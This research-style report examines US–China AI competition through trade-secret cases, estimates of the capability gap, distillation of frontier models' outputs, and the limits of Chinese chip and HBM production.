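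None of the seven categories covers the design of a language model, its training data or a learning algorithm. This fits the view that hardware integration is valuable, but Ding's job limited what he could take. Google gave him access to data center files because he worked on data center software, and an employee who trained Gemini might have taken something else.

The case also suggests that engineering knowledge doesn't stay entirely in people's heads. Google had written down a great deal of it, and a Zhisuan document for colleagues included the line "we just need to replicate and upgrade it." To investors, however, Ding presented himself as one of only ten people who could replicate the system, according to Bloomberg Law. That scarcity would matter only if the documents were not enough. The indictment describes a cluster system that Zhisuan proposed to develop, not one it had built, so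 the case can't show how far the files would have taken the company without Google's chips and engineers.

### xAI against OpenAI

xAI treated both code and construction skill as secrets when it sued OpenAI in September 2025. Its complaint accused OpenAI of recruiting people who knew its source code and its "operational advantages in launching data centers," as Claims Journal's *Musk’s xAI Accuses Rival OpenAI of Stealing Trade Secrets* (2025) reports. According to Courthouse News, it focused on three former employees. xAI had already sued one of them, the engineer Xuechen Li, for stealing confidential information. It alleged that a second engineer, Jimmy Fraiture, had been "harvesting" source code, and that an unnamed finance executive took its "secret sauce" for deploying data centers quickly to OpenAI.

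An amended complaint went into more detail. According to Beck Reed Riden's *xAI Files Amended Complaint Against OpenAI*, the claimed secrets include the code and training processes of xAI's Grok models, the clusters that serve them, and the cabling and power of the company's data centers. If a company can connect and power its chips a few months sooner, it can start training that much sooner. But a plaintiff has good reason to claim as many secrets as it can, so the list is weaker evidence of what matters than Ding's choice of files.

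Judge Rita Lin dismissed the suit in February 2026 but allowed xAI to amend it. According to Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Beats X.AI Trade Secrets Lawsuit Over Ex-Staff, Code* (2026), she wrote that xAI "does not point to any misconduct by OpenAI." xAI had pointed to eight employees who left for OpenAI at about the same time, but it gave no facts to show that OpenAI encouraged them to steal or that they used stolen secrets in their new jobs.

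She dismissed the revised suit in June, this time without letting xAI amend it. She found that xAI had not shown that OpenAI persuaded Li to reveal anything confidential, or that OpenAI's engineers knew he might have done so, as Claims Journal's *Judge Dismisses Musk’s xAI Trade Secret Lawsuit Against OpenAI* (2026) reports. In the separate case against Li, the court had found that xAI was likely to succeed and had temporarily barred him from working on generative AI for OpenAI or other competitors.

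Lin also held that asking a new hire to talk about past work is not the same as encouraging theft, according to Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Again Defeats X.AI Trade Secrets Suit Over Code, Ex-Staff* (2026). California, where most US frontier developers are based, refuses to enforce most agreements that stop employees from joining a competitor. A company there can legally hire an engineer for their years of experience with large clusters as long as the engineer doesn't bring or reveal the former employer's secrets, though experience and secrets are hard to separate in practice.

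### Why few thefts reach a court

xAI's suit ended before the court considered whether the alleged secrets had improved OpenAI's models. Beck Reed Riden's *The Black Box Problem in AI Trade Secret Litigation* argues that this would have been very hard to prove. A copied program may contain recognizable passages, but an outsider can't easily tell from a finished model's weights which training methods produced them. The lack of a court ruling that a stolen algorithm helped a rival is therefore poor evidence that stolen algorithms don't help.

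Court cases also cover only the thefts that someone noticed. Google discovered Ding's main uploads in late December 2023, 19 months after they began, even though he had moved more than a thousand documents through a monitored network. By then he had also uploaded more files from China and presented his company at an investor conference in Beijing. An employee who remembers a few lines of code and mentions them in conversation leaves no network record.

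This difference biases the cases toward engineering files. Suppose 50 employees take cluster documents, another 50 take an algorithm in their heads, and companies catch 40 percent of the first group and 2 percent of the second. Prosecutors would see 20 thefts of documents and one of an algorithm, although the two were equally common. If Amodei is right about secrets that fit in a few lines, the most valuable thefts are among the least likely to reach a court.

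Even in the known cases, people have tried to take different kinds of knowledge. Ding copied chip and cluster designs, xAI accused former employees of taking code and data center know-how, and the former OpenAI engineer allegedly bugged a conference room to hear executives' conversations. Rongshu wanted to hire Ding himself as its chief technology officer, much as China's chip industry has recruited former ASML engineers. Companies would have less reason to hire these people if documents alone were enough.

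## How fast rivals catch up, and by what means

Very little of the knowledge that moves between AI companies comes up in court. But a rival can use a good method to build a better model however it learned the method, so the speed of catching up depends on leaks, hiring, copying and independent discovery together. Comparing rivals with different resources also helps to separate the effects of ideas, chips and execution. DeepSeek has had strong engineers but few chips, while Meta and xAI have had plenty of chips.

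### Measuring the gap

Standard tests, or benchmarks, stop being informative once the best models get nearly everything right. The Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) avoids this by combining scores from many benchmarks on one scale, as Epoch AI explains. It gives each model a capability c. Each benchmark gets a difficulty d and a slope s, which measures how sharply scores rise with capability. A statistical fit finds the values that best predict the scores that models actually got:

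expected score = 1 / (1 + e^(−s × (c − d)))

Epoch AI rates the capability of models and the difficulty of benchmarks on the same scale. A model should score 50 percent on a benchmark whose difficulty equals the model's capability. Claude 3.5 Sonnet, from June 2024, has a rating of 130 points, and GPT-5, from August 2025, has 150. Epoch AI finds that the highest rating has risen by 14 points a year since the first reasoning models came out in September 2024.

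By this measure, every model at the frontier since 2023 has come from the United States. Chinese models have trailed by four to 14 months, with an average of seven, according to Epoch AI. The gap has grown at times as well as shrunk. *China's Adversarial AI Distillation of US Frontier Models*, a report from the American think tank SCSP, gives differences of about 26 points in September 2023, 3 in January 2025 and 9 in November 2025.

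Epoch AI reports that since January 2026, the best open-weight models have trailed the best closed ones by an average of four months and 8 points. The frontier usually gains 14 points a year, so gaining 8 points would take almost seven months. Closed models must therefore have been improving faster than usual, or in jumps that aren't visible in the average rate.

The US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI, 2026) uses a simpler version of the same method and gives equal weight to cybersecurity, software engineering, natural science, abstract reasoning and mathematics. It put DeepSeek V4 Pro, the best Chinese model it had tested by April 2026, about eight months behind. V4 Pro scored 800 on CAISI's scale and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 scored 1,260, which means GPT-5.5 had more than twelve times the odds of solving a given task.

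On July 16, the Chinese company Moonshot announced Kimi K3, which has 2.8 trillion parameters, almost three times as many as its predecessor. The testing firm Artificial Analysis (2026) ranked it third in the world, behind Anthropic's Fable 5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. Analysts had not expected China to produce such a powerful model until early 2027, according to Fortune's *Moonshot's Kimi K3 pushes Chinese AI into Fable-level territory* (2026). Chow (2026) wrote in *As US-Chinese AI model gap narrows, what next for Washington?* that the American lead had seemingly shrunk from months to weeks.

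Closer measurement gave mixed results. *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?*, by the pseudonymous analyst scaling01 (2026), estimated the gap at less than two months using Artificial Analysis's index, but about five months using a preliminary ECI score of 155.5. *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, published shortly before by Britain's AI Security Institute, found that the leading open-weight models matched closed models released four to seven months earlier, compared with a gap of six to ten months through most of 2025. *Import AI 465* (Clark, 2026) adds that this comparison used 70 tests of narrow skills and that the gap was slightly longer on extended attacks against simulated networks.

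| Follower | Months behind | Measure |
|---|---|---|
| Chinese models since 2023 | 7 on average (4 to 14) | ECI, Epoch AI |
| Open-weight models since January 2026 | 4 on average | ECI, Epoch AI |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 8 | Five areas, CAISI |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 2 | Benchmarks that DeepSeek chose |
| GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4 Pro | 4 to 7 | Cybersecurity, AISI |
| Kimi K3 | 1.2 to 1.6 | Artificial Analysis index, scaling01 |
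| Kimi K3 | 4.4 to 5.3 | Preliminary ECI, scaling01 |

### Why the estimates disagree

The two figures for V4 Pro differ because different people chose the tests. CAISI fixed its list before seeing any results and included tests that developers could not have trained on. On GPQA-Diamond, a public science exam, V4 Pro scored 90 percent and GPT-5.5 scored 96. On PortBench, a private test of rewriting programs in another language, V4 Pro scored 44 percent and GPT-5.5 scored 78.

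Kimi K3's results depend on the type of task. Agent work and short programming problems make up 58 percent of Artificial Analysis's index, and K3 is very good at both. It also came first in a ranking of web page design by human voters. The Decoder's *Moonshot's Kimi K3 outperforms Fable 5 in frontend code* reports that K3 got only about 39 percent on the hardest tier of FrontierMath, a set of expert-level mathematics problems, while some American models scored close to 90. *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) reports that in 41 attempts to exploit flaws in browser software, K3 never managed to run code of its own choosing on the target, while the best American models did so in 20 on average.

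Old tests can also make a gap look smaller than it is. Cloutier, Kan and colleagues (2026) warn in *Are Open Models Catching Up?* against measuring every generation of models with one set of benchmarks, because each benchmark is a product of its era. If leader and follower both score 97 percent on a two-year-old exam, that exam can't measure the leader's advantage.

Percentages are the least useful measure of the gap. China Daily's *China narrowing AI gap with US* (2026) put the performance gap at around 3 percent, the lowest on record. Fable 5 and Kimi K3 also differ by 3 percent in the ECI scores SCSP gives them, 163 and 158. But the zero on that scale is arbitrary, so subtracting 100 from every score would turn the 3 percent into 8 without changing the difference in ability. The frontier usually takes about four months to gain five points.

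Most of these figures measure how long ago the leader was as good as the follower is now. The time the follower will need to reach the leader's present level can be much longer. Anthropic announced Mythos Preview, a model for selected users, in April 2026. Based on the trends in July, scaling01 projected that a Chinese model would match it in March 2027, eleven months after the announcement. Anthropic's staff had been using a version of Mythos Preview for six weeks before the announcement, so release dates alone understate the lead.

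A reasonable estimate of the gap in mid-2026 is four to eight months, though K3 was only weeks behind in a few of the most visible skills. Estimates from later in the year are no lower. In November, Dan Wang of the Hoover Institution wrote in Freedom Frequency's *America and China* that the American lead was six to nine months.

### Two fast replications

OpenAI released a preview of its reasoning model o1 on September 12, 2024, and DeepSeek released R1 a little over four months later. R1 scored 139.3 on the ECI, between the small version of o1 (136.6) and the full version (142.7). Epoch AI estimates that R1 took 4 × 10²⁴ FLOP to train and o1 about ten times as much, but calls the o1 figure speculative. For that figure, Epoch assumes that OpenAI built o1 on GPT-4o and added little compute.

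Most of the compute used to make R1 went into its base model, DeepSeek-V3, which took about 3.3 × 10²⁴ FLOP. Training it to reason added roughly a fifth to that. A company with a good base model could therefore copy the most important new method in years with fairly little extra compute, once it knew the method existed.

Until then, secrecy had worked well. OpenAI had reportedly kept the method to itself for ten months, so R1 came more than a year after the discovery but only four months after the public learned of it. Epoch AI has also heard that Anthropic reproduced the approach within about two weeks of o1's announcement. This is unconfirmed, and Anthropic didn't release its own reasoning model until February 2025, a month after R1. If the story is true, release dates can be a poor guide to when a company learned a method.

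The academic imitation of AlphaFold 2 is an older case with better records. DeepMind announced its results in late 2020 but did not publish the full method until July 15, 2021, the same day the academic team published its own system, RoseTTAFold. The academics had known the broad outline of DeepMind's design, but not the detailed architecture or the training techniques. On proteins from a prediction contest, RoseTTAFold had an average accuracy score of 80.3 percent, compared with 90.2 percent for AlphaFold 2.

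Epoch AI estimates that RoseTTAFold used about half as much compute as AlphaFold 2, 1.4 × 10²¹ FLOP against 3 × 10²¹. But RoseTTAFold's team trained it on 64 Nvidia V100s for four weeks, and Epoch's estimate fits only the slower of that chip's two 16-bit modes. In the faster mode, the chips would have performed about 5.8 × 10²¹ operations. RoseTTAFold may therefore have needed more compute than AlphaFold 2 to reach a lower score, which would mean that AlphaFold 2's unpublished details mattered a lot. In either case, a university could afford 64 chips for a month. Nobody can copy a frontier language model on that budget, so the outline of a method is less useful to an academic team today.

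### Companies with plenty of chips that fell behind

Elon Musk's xAI started in 2023 with a lot of money and no models, although its founders included researchers from OpenAI and Google DeepMind. Two years later, its Grok 4 scored 147.4 on the ECI, slightly more than OpenAI's o3, which had come out three months earlier. A newcomer would have been very unlikely to get so close so quickly if the leaders' advantage depended on secrets that money can't buy.

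But xAI needed an enormous amount of compute to do it. Epoch AI estimates that Grok 4 took 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP and that GPT-5, which scored 150 a month later, took 6.6 × 10²⁵. If both figures are right, OpenAI got a better model from about an eighth of the compute. Epoch AI calls both of them speculative. Its estimate for the earlier Grok 3, 3.5 × 10²⁶ FLOP, is firmer, and the result is worse:

| Model | Training compute | ECI |
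|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3, March 2025 version | 3.4 × 10²⁴ | 136.5 |
| Grok 3 | 3.5 × 10²⁶ | 138.7 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 4.0 × 10²⁴ | 139.3 |

The version of xAI's Grok 3 in this table was not a reasoning model, so V3 is the fairer comparison. Grok 3 used a hundred times as much compute as V3 and scored about two points higher, which is equivalent to about two months of frontier progress. The margins of error overlap.

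This is strong evidence that compute does not turn into capability automatically, but it doesn't prove that DeepSeek had secrets xAI lacked. A company with a new cluster and a late start may reasonably use compute inefficiently to save time. Very large training runs may also improve a model's general knowledge in ways the index measures poorly. And if DeepSeek trained on the outputs of stronger models, some of the compute behind its scores belonged to other companies.

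Meta is a clearer case of poor execution, because it had enough chips to build a better model than Llama 4. Muse Spark, the first model from its new research group, scored 155.1 in April 2026. Anthropic and OpenAI had passed that score two months earlier, according to Epoch AI's data.

In the same month, Moonshot's Kimi K2.6 scored 151.6 and Z.ai's GLM-5.1 scored 149.9. Both companies could read the same papers as Meta but had much less compute. Their lower scores fit the view that chips determine how close a follower can get, but the knowledge Meta's recruits brought could also explain the difference.

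### How distillation works

A follower can also learn from a leader's finished model without knowing how the leader made it. Distillation usually takes four steps:

1. The follower collects questions and tasks that cover the skills it wants.
2. It sends them to the stronger model, called the teacher, and saves the answers.
3. It throws out bad answers, for example by running the code or having another model grade the work.
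4. It trains its own model, the student, to produce the remaining answers.

In the original form of distillation, the student also learns the probability the teacher gives to every possible next token. Customers of a closed model normally see only the finished text, which carries less information.

For a 2024 paper, researchers at Shanghai Jiao Tong University selected about 5,000 answers from o1, translated them with a cheaper OpenAI model and assembled 10,750 training examples in two languages. They used these to train a 72-billion-parameter model from Alibaba. AsiaOne's *China taps US AI models to train homegrown rivals* (2026), which carries a Reuters investigation, describes the project but does not give its cost. A former Alibaba engineer told Reuters that the technique is attractive because a team pays for an expensive query once and can reuse the answer many times.

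Distillation can require little text. DeepSeek used 800,000 examples, or about 4 billion tokens, to distill R1 into smaller models. Pre-training V3 took 3,700 times as many tokens.

Distillation makes it hard to infer that a leader had no secrets just because a rival caught up quickly. Suppose a leader has a secret reinforcement learning method that makes its model very good at finding bugs. A follower collects a million of the model's bug fixes and trains on them. Its model then finds bugs almost as well and gets a similar benchmark score. The follower still doesn't know how the leader did it, although an outsider might conclude from the scores that the method had leaked or had never mattered. To improve in the same way again, the follower will have to wait for the leader's next release.

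A follower in that position would stay several months behind for years, which is roughly what Chinese developers have done. Steady leaks of methods would produce the same pattern. Cases where a leader withholds a model can help distinguish the two explanations, because withholding cuts off distillation but employees can still talk or change jobs. If followers matched the skills of a withheld model as quickly as those of a public one, distillation could not be the main cause.

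K3's weakness at exploiting software flaws may be an early clue that Moonshot trained it on answers from American models. The public versions of those models have safeguards that restrict this kind of work, so a company that trains on their answers would collect few good examples of it. The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin* also connects the cyber results with the allegations of distillation. But K3 was weak at advanced mathematics too, which the safeguards don't restrict, and Moonshot may simply have put more effort into programming and office tasks.

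### The accusations

In February 2026, Anthropic accused DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax of using fraudulent accounts to collect answers from its Claude models on a large scale. It made a similar accusation against operators linked to Alibaba in June. SCSP lists the number of exchanges Anthropic attributed to each company. The last column below assumes 10,000 tokens per exchange, the figure Epoch AI used for MiniMax.

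| Company | Exchanges with Claude, at least | Approximate tokens |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek | 150,000 | 1.5 billion |
| Moonshot | 3.4 million | 34 billion |
| MiniMax | 13 million | 130 billion |
| Alibaba | 28.8 million | 288 billion |

DeepSeek collected less than half as much data from Claude's answers as it used to distill R1 into smaller models, so those answers can't explain much of its success. MiniMax and Alibaba collected enough to matter. Nathan Lambert, who writes about open models, thinks 100 billion tokens could meaningfully improve a model's post-training.

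Nobody has independently verified these counts, and Anthropic competes with all four companies and wants tighter controls on China. But the counts are lower limits and cover only Claude. A company could also have collected answers from OpenAI's or Google's models. Epoch AI mentions an analysis of characteristic words and phrases that suggests DeepSeek switched from training on OpenAI's outputs to training on Google's, but is unsure how much weight to give it.

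The Chinese side has mostly defended distillation. At meetings in Chengdu in July, US officials warned that some of the collection could amount to theft of intellectual property. A US official told Reuters that Chinese regulators replied that distillation was a standard technique and said they were open to acting against actual theft, but made no concrete commitments. Alibaba did not respond to Reuters' request for comment on its research.

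Reuters reviewed more than 300 Chinese academic papers, patents, company disclosures, job advertisements and government documents for an investigation published in November. These documents show that distillation has spread from academic experiments into ordinary industrial use, with software to automate it and specialist staff to prepare the data. In one paper, Alibaba researchers used GPT-4 and GPT-4o to write training material in languages other than Chinese. In another, researchers from Shanghai Jiao Tong University and the delivery company Meituan had GPT-4o plan how several AI agents should divide a programming job, then trained a smaller model on the plans.

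Government documents encourage distillation as a way to spread AI across manufacturing, but they contain no instruction for companies to distill American models. OpenAI and Anthropic restrict the use of their models' outputs to train competing models.

These documents are good evidence that the technique is common, but weaker evidence about China's best models, because the published examples mostly concern small models and narrow tasks. A US official told Reuters that the US government considers industrial-scale distillation the main reason for China's progress. Two people familiar with Chinese developers' work disagreed and also credited engineering, algorithms, data and model design.

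The timing gives some support to the second view. The ECI gap had already fallen from about 26 points to 3 by January 2025, more than a year before Anthropic's accusations, though companies may have been distilling earlier without anyone reporting it. *On Kimi K3, Its Capabilities and Related Discontents* says distillation from Claude clearly contributed to Moonshot's model but is "nothing close to the whole story."

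### How much distillation saves

Epoch AI's best guess is that distillation can cut the compute a follower needs by a factor of several across a broad range of skills. The evidence is thin and points in different directions:

- After distillation from R1, Alibaba's Qwen2.5 models matched other models that had several times their pre-training compute on GPQA-Diamond. On a mathematics benchmark, the saving was more than a hundredfold.
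- Olmo 3, an open model, beat others of its size with a sixth of the training tokens. Distillation was only one part of its recipe, so it can't have saved more than that.
- OpenAI's "mini" models probably have several times fewer parameters than the models OpenAI distilled them from, and users like them almost as well. People preferred GPT-5 to GPT-5 mini only about 56 percent of the time.

The last comparison makes the student look better than it is. GPT-5 mini scores four to six points below GPT-5 on the ECI, depending on the version of the index. That gap is equivalent to four or five months of frontier progress.

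The savings also shrink when the student is much smaller than the teacher. R1, the teacher, scored 79.8 percent on AIME, a mathematics competition. Its students scored 72.6 percent with 32 billion parameters, 55.5 percent with 7 billion and 28.9 percent with 1.5 billion. A follower that wants a broadly capable model still has to train a large one.

It also has to do its own reinforcement learning. A teacher's answers show what success looks like, but a model that works through long tasks has to learn by trial and error to recover from its own mistakes. Finally, the method depends on access, and a leader can keep its best model to itself or limit it to customers it trusts.

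### Can a follower make up for a tenfold compute gap?

Epoch AI argues that innovation, copying and distillation together probably can't close the gap between leading AI developers and their rivals. A method narrows the gap only if it helps the follower more than the leader.

Followers have a reason to innovate because a shortage of chips makes efficiency more valuable to them, and a leader may not want to risk an untested idea on a huge training run. But leaders can run more experiments and pay more for talent, and they gain most from methods that work better at scale. OpenAI and Google, both rich in compute, produced the Transformer, scaling laws and reasoning models. By comparison, Moonshot developed a new way of passing information between a model's layers that saved 20 percent of training compute, according to *Kimi K3 reveals how a giant frontier AI model works*. That makes training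 1.25 times as efficient, so Moonshot would need more than ten such ideas to offset a tenfold gap in compute, even if their gains multiplied fully. Moonshot also published the idea, so its richer rivals can use it too.

Copying also helps both leaders and followers, and it takes time. Even if a follower understood a new model's methods on the day of its release, it might need three months to train its own version. Only distillation clearly favors the follower. If it reduces what the follower needs by a factor of four, a tenfold gap shrinks to 2.5-fold.

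In a rough comparison using Epoch AI's data, Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet, released in February 2025, scored 141.6 with an estimated 3.3 × 10²⁵ FLOP. Three months later, DeepSeek's updated R1 scored 141.8 with 4 × 10²⁴, about an eighth as much. At the threefold annual progress reported by Ho and colleagues, the compute needed would fall by a factor of only 1.3 in three months. The remaining factor of six must come from distillation, DeepSeek's own methods and errors in the estimates. So a follower can overcome a large compute gap when it aims for a level that another developer has already reached. But by then OpenAI's o3 was five points ahead.

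The rest of 2025 is a better test, because the training compute of leading Chinese open-weight models barely changed. R1 took 4.0 × 10²⁴ FLOP in January, a version of Alibaba's Qwen3 took 4.8 × 10²⁴ in July and Kimi K2 Thinking took 4.2 × 10²⁴ in November. Their best score rose from 139.3 to 145.3, and chips can explain very little of that gain. Over roughly the same period, the American frontier rose from 142.7 (o1) to 154.0 (Google's Gemini 3 Pro). Better methods, data and distillation together let Chinese developers advance about half as fast as the frontier with nearly constant training compute, but the gap grew from 3 points to 9.

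More compute would not automatically have closed the gap. Alibaba's closed model Qwen3-Max scored the same as the open Qwen3 even though it used about three times as much compute, by a speculative estimate.

In 2026, Chinese developers moved to much larger models. DeepSeek V4 Pro, with 1.6 trillion parameters, was still eight months behind by CAISI's measure, but Kimi K3, with 2.8 trillion, came closer. *On Kimi K3, Its Capabilities and Related Discontents* notes that K3's preliminary ECI score lies exactly on the existing Chinese trend, and doubts that the model is much better in practice than its size would suggest. If that is right, much of K3's improvement came from training a bigger model, which a company can do only if it has enough chips.

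## Chip production: the know-how that is hardest to copy

Chinese developers can get a limited supply of Nvidia chips, either within American rules or through smugglers, or they can use chips from Chinese designers, of which Huawei is the largest. Huawei has to make its chips without much of the help that Nvidia gets from Taiwanese, Korean and Dutch companies, so its results are good evidence of how hard those companies' know-how is to copy. That know-how could explain much of the gap between American and Chinese developers, but it can't explain why OpenAI is ahead of Meta, since both can buy from the same suppliers.

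### How a factory makes an AI chip

A chip factory starts with a wafer, a disc of silicon 30 centimeters across. It coats the wafer with a light-sensitive material, and a lithography machine projects part of a circuit pattern onto the coating. Other machines then etch away material along the pattern or add new layers. After hundreds of steps, the wafer holds dozens of identical rectangles called dies, each with billions of transistors, the tiny switches that do the computing.

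Chip manufacturers name each generation of their process, called a process node, after a length such as 7 or 3 nanometers, but the number no longer describes any part of the chip. Transistor density is a better guide to how advanced a process is. According to Epoch AI's 2026 study of Huawei's roadmap, TSMC's process for Nvidia's new Rubin chips fits about 224 million transistors per square millimeter. SMIC, China's leading chip manufacturer, fits 113 million with its best process in mass production.

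SMIC is behind mainly because it has no extreme ultraviolet (EUV) machines. EUV light has a wavelength of 13.5 nanometers, compared with 193 for the deep ultraviolet (DUV) light that SMIC uses, so it can draw much finer lines. To make fine patterns with DUV, a factory must split each one across several exposures and align them almost perfectly. This technique, called multipatterning, takes more machine time and creates more chances for error. CSIS's *Breakthroughs or Boasts?* notes that China made its much-publicized 7-nanometer chips on DUV machines that it had stockpiled from ASML before restrictions took effect. American Affairs reports that SMIC pushes these machines beyond their intended capabilities, often with low and inconsistent yields.

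Making high-bandwidth memory takes different skills. The manufacturer stacks thin memory dies and runs vertical connections through them, and one bad layer can ruin the stack. If each layer has a 95 percent chance of working and bonding properly, a stack of 8 succeeds 66 percent of the time and a stack of 12 succeeds 54 percent of the time. Epoch AI thinks CXMT, China's largest memory maker, is more likely to be mass-producing 8-layer stacks than 12-layer ones.

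The last stage is packaging. A logic die can't be much larger than 850 square millimeters, so designers put several side by side. Nvidia's Blackwell has two large logic dies and eight HBM stacks, all on an interposer, a slab of silicon with dense copper wiring. A fault at this stage can waste every good part in the package.

### Why yield governs output

A faulty die costs as much to make as a good one. If defects fall at random on a wafer, with an average of D per square centimeter, the share of dies of area A that escape them all is:

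Y = e^(−D × A)

Huawei's main AI chip in 2025, the Ascend 910C, has two logic dies of about 665 square millimeters each. Its successor, the Ascend 950, has two of about 400 square millimeters each. The following table compares them, assuming an illustrative 0.2 defects per square centimeter and ignoring the dies lost at the wafer's round edge.

| | 665 mm² dies | 400 mm² dies |
|---|---|---|
| Yield | 26% | 45% |
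| Dies on a wafer | 106 | 177 |
| Working dies | 28 | 79 |
| Two-die chips | 14 | 39 |

With the smaller dies, the same wafer gives almost three times as many chips. Each chip has 40 percent less silicon, but the total area of working silicon rises by 70 percent. Epoch AI thinks this is probably why Huawei shrank its dies. TSMC reportedly made many of the 910C's logic dies, while the 950 depends much more on SMIC, whose process is less mature.

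Halving the defect density to 0.1 would raise the yield of the larger dies from 26 to 51 percent, almost doubling the factory's output without any new machines. To get there, engineers have to find which machine, chemical or setting is causing the defects, and much of what they learn applies only to their own factory and process.

The formula is a simplification. Real defects tend to cluster, which spares more dies than random scattering would, and designers can switch off a faulty part of a die and sell the rest. SMIC doesn't publish its defect density, so outsiders have to infer its yields.

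### Huawei's output and Nvidia's

Epoch AI estimates that Huawei will produce 1.5 million AI chips in 2026 and Nvidia 5.9 million. The gap in computing capacity is much larger. Judging by chip specifications, Huawei's output would equal 0.88 million Nvidia H100s and Nvidia's would equal 23 million, so Huawei would produce less than 4 percent as much computing capacity as Nvidia. Even at the ends of Epoch AI's uncertainty ranges most favorable to Huawei, the figure is only 6 percent.

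The estimate depends on where Huawei gets its memory:

| Chip | Memory | Chips in 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Ascend 950PR | Slower memory, probably Chinese | 750,000 |
| Ascend 910C | Stockpiled and smuggled foreign HBM | 430,000 |
| Ascend 950DT | Chinese HBM | 240,000 |
| Ascend 950DT | Smuggled HBM | 80,000 |

About a third of these chips therefore need foreign memory, and only a sixth use Chinese HBM. The total matches what Huawei expects to ship, according to the Wall Street Journal.

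On this scale, a 910C counts as 0.76 of an H100 and an Ascend 950 as about 0.5. Part of the drop comes from how the chips are rated. The 910C can't calculate directly with 8-bit numbers, so Epoch AI rates it on 16-bit work instead. But the 950 also has much less silicon. As Huawei relies more on Chinese factories, the number of chips it makes can grow faster than their total computing capacity.

When a model generates text, chips often wait for data from memory, and Huawei compares better on memory bandwidth than on arithmetic. If Huawei's 950DT costs $20,000, as Epoch AI assumes, it offers the same memory bandwidth per dollar as Nvidia's B300 at $40,000, but only about 30 percent as much arithmetic per dollar. Huawei's less mature software lowers its chips' real performance below what their specifications suggest.

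Huawei also partly makes up for its weaker chips by connecting more of them. Its planned SuperPoD connects 8,192 chips, while each of Nvidia's current racks connects 72. In Nvidia's rack, any chip can exchange data with any other at full speed. Huawei can't provide that for thousands of chips, so distant ones share links that may become congested. Epoch AI thinks systems of this kind could narrow the gap in practice, but Huawei hasn't published the measurements needed to judge them.

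### Why memory is the bottleneck

A year earlier, in the SemiAnalysis report *Huawei Ascend Production Ramp*, Patel, Kourabi and colleagues (2025) were very optimistic about China's ability to make logic dies. They conservatively put SMIC's capacity for advanced chips at 60,000 wafers a month in 2026. At the illustrative yield above, SMIC could make about 28 million chips of the Ascend 950's size a year if it made nothing else. Their own estimate was also in the tens of millions. They thought Huawei could produce more than 5 million 910Cs in 2026 with unlimited HBM and a realistic share of SMIC's capacity.

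That would be about 3.8 million H100-equivalents, or a sixth of Nvidia's output. But they expected CXMT to make only about 2 million HBM stacks, enough for 250,000 to 300,000 chips, and concluded that export controls were working.

On Chinese HBM alone, their forecast is close to Epoch AI's 240,000 chips. The agreement is weaker evidence than it looks, because Epoch AI took its figures for CXMT's wafer capacity from SemiAnalysis. Epoch AI's total is five times higher because it assumes more memory from other sources:

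- Epoch AI counts the 950PR, which probably uses memory similar to that in phones and laptops. Patel and colleagues had dismissed such memory as unsuitable for leading models. Huawei designed the chip for prefill, the stage in which a model reads a user's prompt, which depends less on memory speed.
- Epoch AI thinks Huawei still had foreign HBM at the start of 2026, while Patel and colleagues expected China to run short by the end of 2025.
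- Epoch AI includes smuggled HBM. It infers the amount from unusual jumps in the revenue of two Samsung distributors and calls the result highly speculative.

A faster start at CXMT would also make a large difference to Huawei's chip output. Epoch AI assumes that CXMT reaches its forecast capacity only at the end of each year, and that it takes five months to go from starting a memory wafer to finishing a chip. These two assumptions cut its estimate for Chinese HBM in 2026 to a quarter of what it would otherwise be. Without them, Huawei could make almost a million chips from domestic HBM.

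CFR's *China's AI Chip Deficit*, which warns against selling China more Nvidia chips, is more pessimistic. It says even a hundredfold increase in Huawei's production by 2027 would not bring it to half of Nvidia's output. This implies Huawei starts from less than 0.5 percent of that output, which is close to Epoch AI's estimate for 2026 if Huawei had only Chinese HBM.

Epoch AI expects Huawei's main problem to change by 2028. It divides Nvidia's advantage into the amount of usable HBM each company has and the computing capacity it pairs with each gigabyte, counting only Chinese HBM for Huawei:

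| Nvidia's advantage | 2026 | 2028 |
|---|---|---|
| Usable HBM | 73 times | 11 times |
| Compute per gigabyte | 2.7 times | 9 times |
| Total compute | about 200 times | about 100 times |

On a logarithmic scale, memory supply accounts for about four-fifths of the gap in 2026 but only half in 2028. By then, CXMT should be making far more HBM, but Nvidia's chips will also be much better.

More memory therefore helps Huawei less than one might expect. Epoch AI estimates that if Huawei smuggled in ten times as much HBM in 2028 as Chinese suppliers provide, at a cost of more than $40 billion, it would still make only 11 percent as much computing capacity as Nvidia. In an optimistic scenario for 2030, China's HBM production grows 18-fold from its level at the end of 2026, and Huawei makes 12 to 18 million H100-equivalents. That would be a large increase for Huawei, but at most 18 percent of what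 Epoch AI expects Nvidia to make in 2028.

### Stacking logic instead of shrinking it

Huawei can't count on denser transistors to improve its chips soon. Epoch AI expects SMIC's next process to raise density by only about 20 percent, so Huawei has to use larger dies, put more dies in each package, or change what the dies do. *How far behind Nvidia is Huawei?* (Somala and Bye, 2026) reports that Huawei now promises a sevenfold improvement over two generations, partly by designing its chips for less precise numbers. Somala and Bye still expect Huawei to stay about four years behind Nvidia until 2030.

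Huawei's long-term plan is LogicFolding, which stacks one logic die on top of another. Two layers can hold up to twice as many transistors in the same footprint, and some signals travel a short distance upward instead of a long way across the die. Huawei is starting with phone chips, and says folding raised the density of its 2026 Kirin chip by 54 percent. The first AI chip to use the technique, the Ascend 990, is due in 2030.

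Yield is a good reason to start with phones. Epoch AI assumes a yield of 70 percent for a phone die of 137 square millimeters. The formula then gives 0.26 defects per square centimeter, so an AI die of 800 square millimeters from the same factory would have a yield of only 12 percent. If Huawei stacks two untested dies, both have to be good, which would happen for 49 percent of phone stacks but less than 2 percent of AI stacks.

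Huawei could avoid much of this loss by testing the dies and bonding only good ones. But Epoch AI says that LogicFolding depends most on machines that bond whole wafers, which join good and bad dies alike. AI chips also draw hundreds of watts, compared with about 10 for a phone chip, so a stack of them is much harder to cool.

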